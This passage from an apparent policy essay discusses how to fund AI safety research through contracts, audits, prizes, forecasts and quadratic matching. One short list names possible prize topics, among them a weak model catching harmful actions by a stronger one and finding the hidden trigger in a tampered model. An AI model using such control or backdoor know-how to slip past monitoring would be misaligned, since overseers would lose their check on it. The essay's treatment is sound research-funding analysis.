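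**Capability spillover.** A method that exposes hidden abilities might also help a developer get better work out of its models. To check for this, the verifier compares general test scores for two copies of a model, one with the method applied and one without. Suppose the difference is 0.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A difference of several points might have made the method worth another £1.5 million to the developer, and there would have been no case for the grant. The contract should set a threshold in advance, reduce the payment if the difference exceeds it, and let an independent panel decide whether to limit publication.

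To show whether the grant is replacing its existing safety spending, the developer reports the staff and computing time of all its safety teams for the two years before the grant and for each year of the project. If three researchers moved to the project from another safety team and nobody replaced them within six months, the fund deducts their salaries. This would catch only the obvious cases of substitution.

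If the tool had caught only 50 models, the developer would have kept £600,000 and lost £900,000 on the project. It would still have had to explain what it tried. Triple Line's *Realising the Potential of International Development Challenge Funds* (2015) summarises a workshop for people who run and use aid funds. Participants saw immediate withdrawal from a failing project as a "disastrous" waste of a chance to learn. The summary also cites an analysis of three portfolios of business projects, of which 10% were flourishing, 57% were on track, 24% were slow and 9% had stalled. Research projects should probably fail more often than these business projects did.

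Triple Line adds that funds rarely count what losing bidders spend. If 40 teams each spend £3,000 on an outline and ten of them then spend £40,000 each on a full proposal, the round costs bidders £520,000. Asking all 40 for full proposals would cost them £1.6 million, much of it for the time of people who could have been doing safety research.

### Making honesty pay

A grantee may be tempted to falsify staff records or conceal failed tests. Let *a* be the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects cheating, *P* everything a cheat loses when caught, and *G* the gain from cheating. Honesty pays when

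*a* × *d* × *P* ≥ *G*.

Suppose the gain is £200,000.

| Chance of an audit | Chance that it detects cheating | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | £1 million |
| 20% | 25% | £4 million |
| 100% | 25% | £800,000 |
| 100% | 50% | £400,000 |

The penalty includes the money that the cheat has to give back. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) separates the two parts in a model of a proposer who can mislead an auditor. With a 5% overall chance of detection, the cheat must forfeit the £200,000 and lose another £3.8 million. The model also includes the cost of producing an honest or a misleading report. If cheating saves £100,000 of work, the real gain is £300,000 and the total penalty has to be £6 million. (The paper's final formula reverses the sign of this saving, but its own definitions give the result here.)

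A fund would struggle to collect £4 million from the developer in the example. Its main sanction is to withhold unpaid money and reclaim what it has already paid, which together come to at most £2 million. If it audits one grant in five, it must therefore catch at least half of the cheating in the grants it audits. After month 23, the fund still holds only £400,000, and recovering the rest might require a lawsuit. To deter cheating with the holdback alone, it would have to audit every such grant and catch half of the cheats. A fund with a few dozen grants can afford to audit all the large ones.

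Better detection also protects honest grantees. Suppose audits wrongly accuse 2% of the honest grantees they examine, and the fund sets the penalty just high enough to deter cheating. An honest grantee's expected loss is then 2% of *G*/*d*, however often the fund audits. That is £16,000 if audits catch a quarter of cheats and £4,000 if they catch all of them. A fund that relies on rare audits and very large penalties will mostly deter small organisations from applying.

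The condition treats a company as one person who weighs gains against losses, but a team leader might earn a bonus from a false result while shareholders pay the penalty. The fund should therefore give staff a confidential way to report problems. Audits do little to prevent distortion, because a developer that trains its tool on models very similar to those in the test has not lied to anyone. The fund has to use undisclosed tests to address this problem.

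### Who should choose the auditor

Auditors who depend on a company for work have a reason to please it. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), shows how much this can matter. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, often for less than the readings would have cost to take. The experiment put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under a different system. These factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. A technical agency repeated 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

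Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard, and many readings fell just below the legal limit. In a summary of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7% of factories exceeding the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and factories reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

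The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors in Gujarat could also measure against a legal limit with an instrument, whereas an AI auditor often has to exercise judgement. But this leaves more room to please a client, which makes independence more important.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Each company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none grew too close to one company. The plan suggests starting from the AI Safety Fund, which already has an outside administrator, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The common fund would pay for checking models, not for research,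 but a challenge fund could use the same assessors as its verifiers. The plan's weakness is that companies could stop contributing after a harsh assessment unless the law required them to pay.

Developers have so far agreed to a system closer to Gujarat's old one. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external auditors by 31 December. The deadline comes from an accord that Duball describes as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it nonbinding. These audits may still be useful, but a fund should not base payments on the findings of an auditor chosen by the grantee.

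### Prizes for safety research

Oscar Delaney, who co-wrote the count of companies' safety papers, set out a case for prizes in July 2026. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, argues that they work best when nobody can predict the winner, a solution is easy to verify and publicity helps. That leads to a ranking much like the one above:

- **Compute verification**, which covers ways to check what AI chips are doing, is the most promising field. One idea is a device that restricts a data centre to running existing models, so that nobody can train new ones there.
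- **Control** falls in the middle. A prize could go to the best system that uses a weak model to catch harmful actions by a stronger one.
- **Interpretability** has some suitable puzzles, such as finding the hidden trigger in a model that someone has tampered with, but the field may change direction within a year.
- **Alignment science and policy** are poor candidates, because nobody can specify a solution in enough detail.

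Compute verification also does well on additionality, which Delaney mentions only in a footnote. Few customers would pay for a device that limits what their data centre can do, so a promise to buy a set number might create a market that would not otherwise exist. An interpretability prize is riskier on this criterion, because a developer might win it with a tool it had already built for its own use.

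A fund should also test current AI systems on a problem before it announces a prize for solving it. If solutions can be checked automatically, these systems can attempt the problem thousands of times. A few weeks of computing might solve it for much less than the prize, or reveal a loophole in the specification.

Delaney also argues that philanthropists whose investments are growing quickly could get more for their money, perhaps more than twice as much, by paying for results later. A reader replied that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the competitors do. If both expect to double their money in a year, competitors will value £2 million next year no more than £1 million today.

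Another reader proposed paying for good work long after it was done. For each of ten years of work, ten successive juries would each award $10 million to whoever had done most that year to make things go well, at a total cost of $1 billion. Later juries would know which ideas had lasted, but they would still have to decide who deserved credit for preventing a disaster that never happened. A small laboratory also cannot pay current salaries with a prize it might win in 2037.

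Very large prizes look like poor value. Rethink Priorities guessed that a well-run $1 billion prize might attract 175,000 hours of research, or about $5,700 an hour. If $100 million drew the same effort, the cost would fall to $570 an hour. These are rough guesses from about 16 hours of work, and the review notes that a true solution could be worth the money at either price. A commenter on *AI safety prizes*, the version that Delaney posted as OscarD (2026), argued that finding entrants and giving them quick feedback matters more than offering a large prize. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety ran a smaller contest that offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. A fund could learn more from several contests of that size than from one very large one.

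### Paying for forecasts and matching developers' money

A bolder option is to pay for reductions in risk, as judged by independent forecasters. For example, the fund might reward a cheap security measure that lowers the forecast chance of someone stealing a model's weights. Investors would back promising teams in return for a share of the reward. Teams could use any method, and the fund could reward progress on goals that no test can measure.

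The payment would depend heavily on noise in the forecasts. Suppose a measure lowers the risk by one percentage point and the fund pays £5 million per point. Ten forecasters estimate the reduction, and their errors have a standard deviation of three points. Their average has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so the payment could easily be £4.7 million too high or too low. Adding more forecasters won't correct misconceptions they share. Teams would also have a reason to spend money on persuading forecasters instead of stopping thieves.

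The fund could improve the idea by asking forecasters to predict the results of real break-in attempts. Once the forecasts are in, it might hire specialists to try to break into a randomly chosen fifth of the protected systems, then reward forecasters for accuracy. This would provide forecasts for every system at a fifth of the cost of testing them all. The forecasts would still only estimate resistance to hired specialists, who may be less capable than a hostile government.

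Developers' own spending might be a better guide to useful research than forecasts. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that governments insure developers against AI disasters and charge them fees that rise with the risk. Developers would then choose safety projects to support, and the government would add money from the fees using a formula called quadratic financing. If developers contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives a total of

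(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

A project with £1 million from one developer gets no public money. If four developers give £250,000 each, the government adds £3 million, for a total of £4 million. The formula therefore favours research that several companies want, and avoids paying a company for work that benefits only itself, such as its own product development.

Quadratic funding is easy to exploit when there are few developers. Suppose one company puts in £1 million and persuades three rivals to add £10,000 each, promising to do the same for them. The total rises to £1.69 million, so £30,000 in token gifts brings in £660,000 of public money. Trout recognises that the scheme needs defences against collusion and fraud. It also depends on the insurance fees, which give developers a reason to reduce risks to the public. Without those fees, developers would tend to back research that serves their shared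 commercial interests, such as better training from human feedback. A fund without them should use joint support from developers only to identify projects to consider.

### Grants, public laboratories and legal duties

For most universities and non-profits, which often share the fund's goals, an ordinary grant may be better than paying for results. In the £40 million fund, £21 million goes to work for which little or no payment depends on results. A donor that doubts it can write good specifications should put even more into such work.

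A public laboratory avoids most of the arguments about whether a company would have done the work anyway. At £250,000 a year for each researcher, including computing, the fund's £31 million in grants could employ about 25 people for five years. They could change direction without renegotiating a contract, and publish embarrassing results without asking a sponsor's permission. But they would need access to developers' models, and the government would have to compete for staff with much richer employers. A laboratory also commits the donor to one team, whereas a competition lets the donor find people it has never heard of.

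Insurance could create another incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* suggests that compulsory insurance might also help with the shortage of exploratory research.

Legal duties work best for safety measures that people already know how to carry out. A law can require every developer to test for a known danger at its own expense. It also protects careful companies from losing customers to less careful ones, a pressure the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, weak minimum standards do not backfire as they did in an earlier model, but strict ones could drive a provider out of the market. Some loss of profit might still be justified if it prevents a catastrophe.

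In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of groups urged the US Senate to make safety standards binding and independent audits compulsory, arguing that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. That is a good reason not to use grants as a substitute for rules. A fund that paid companies to run basic tests would teach them to wait for payment before running tests they should run anyway.

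The rules were still uncertain in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before the US Congress, none of which was law. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. A fund could use that time to pay for better tests, which regulators would need under any of the bills. Once a law required a company to run those tests, the fund should stop paying for that work.

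### Rich companies, secrecy and publicity

Any fund that pays leading developers will give public money to some of the world's richest companies. The rules limit this by capping the developers' share at an eighth of the budget and requiring each company to show that it had turned the project down. But taxpayers may reasonably ask why such companies should receive anything. A levy on developers, like the contributions that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, would address this objection better than any test of additionality. The industry would then pay for research that benefits the public, and the competition would determine who did it. If the donor cannot raise a levy and the public objects strongly, the donor should drop the developers' share and accept that some useful work won't happen.

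Competition can also make rivals more secretive. Delaney warns that prizes discourage teams from sharing early results and lead them to duplicate each other's work. A fund can reduce this by paying for each improvement on the best published result. If the best published tool catches 50 models and a team publishes one that catches 65, the team earns the reward for going from 50 to 65. The next team can build on that tool but earns money only for catching more than 65. A team that delays publishing may lose the reward to a rival, and splitting one advance into several papers earns nothing extra. Results that would help attackers need a different rule, and the fund could pay for them once the developer has shared them with other developers and a government institute under agreed security conditions.

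For a company with billions in cash, the good publicity from an award may be worth more than the grant. The fund should therefore announce awards without forecasts or ceremonies, and forbid grantees to cite an award as evidence that their models are safe. It should publish every final result, including failures, next to the original promise. Companies can then earn prestige by succeeding, and the threat of losing it makes the audit condition easier to meet, because a public finding that a developer had falsified its results would probably hurt it far more than losing a £400,000 holdback.
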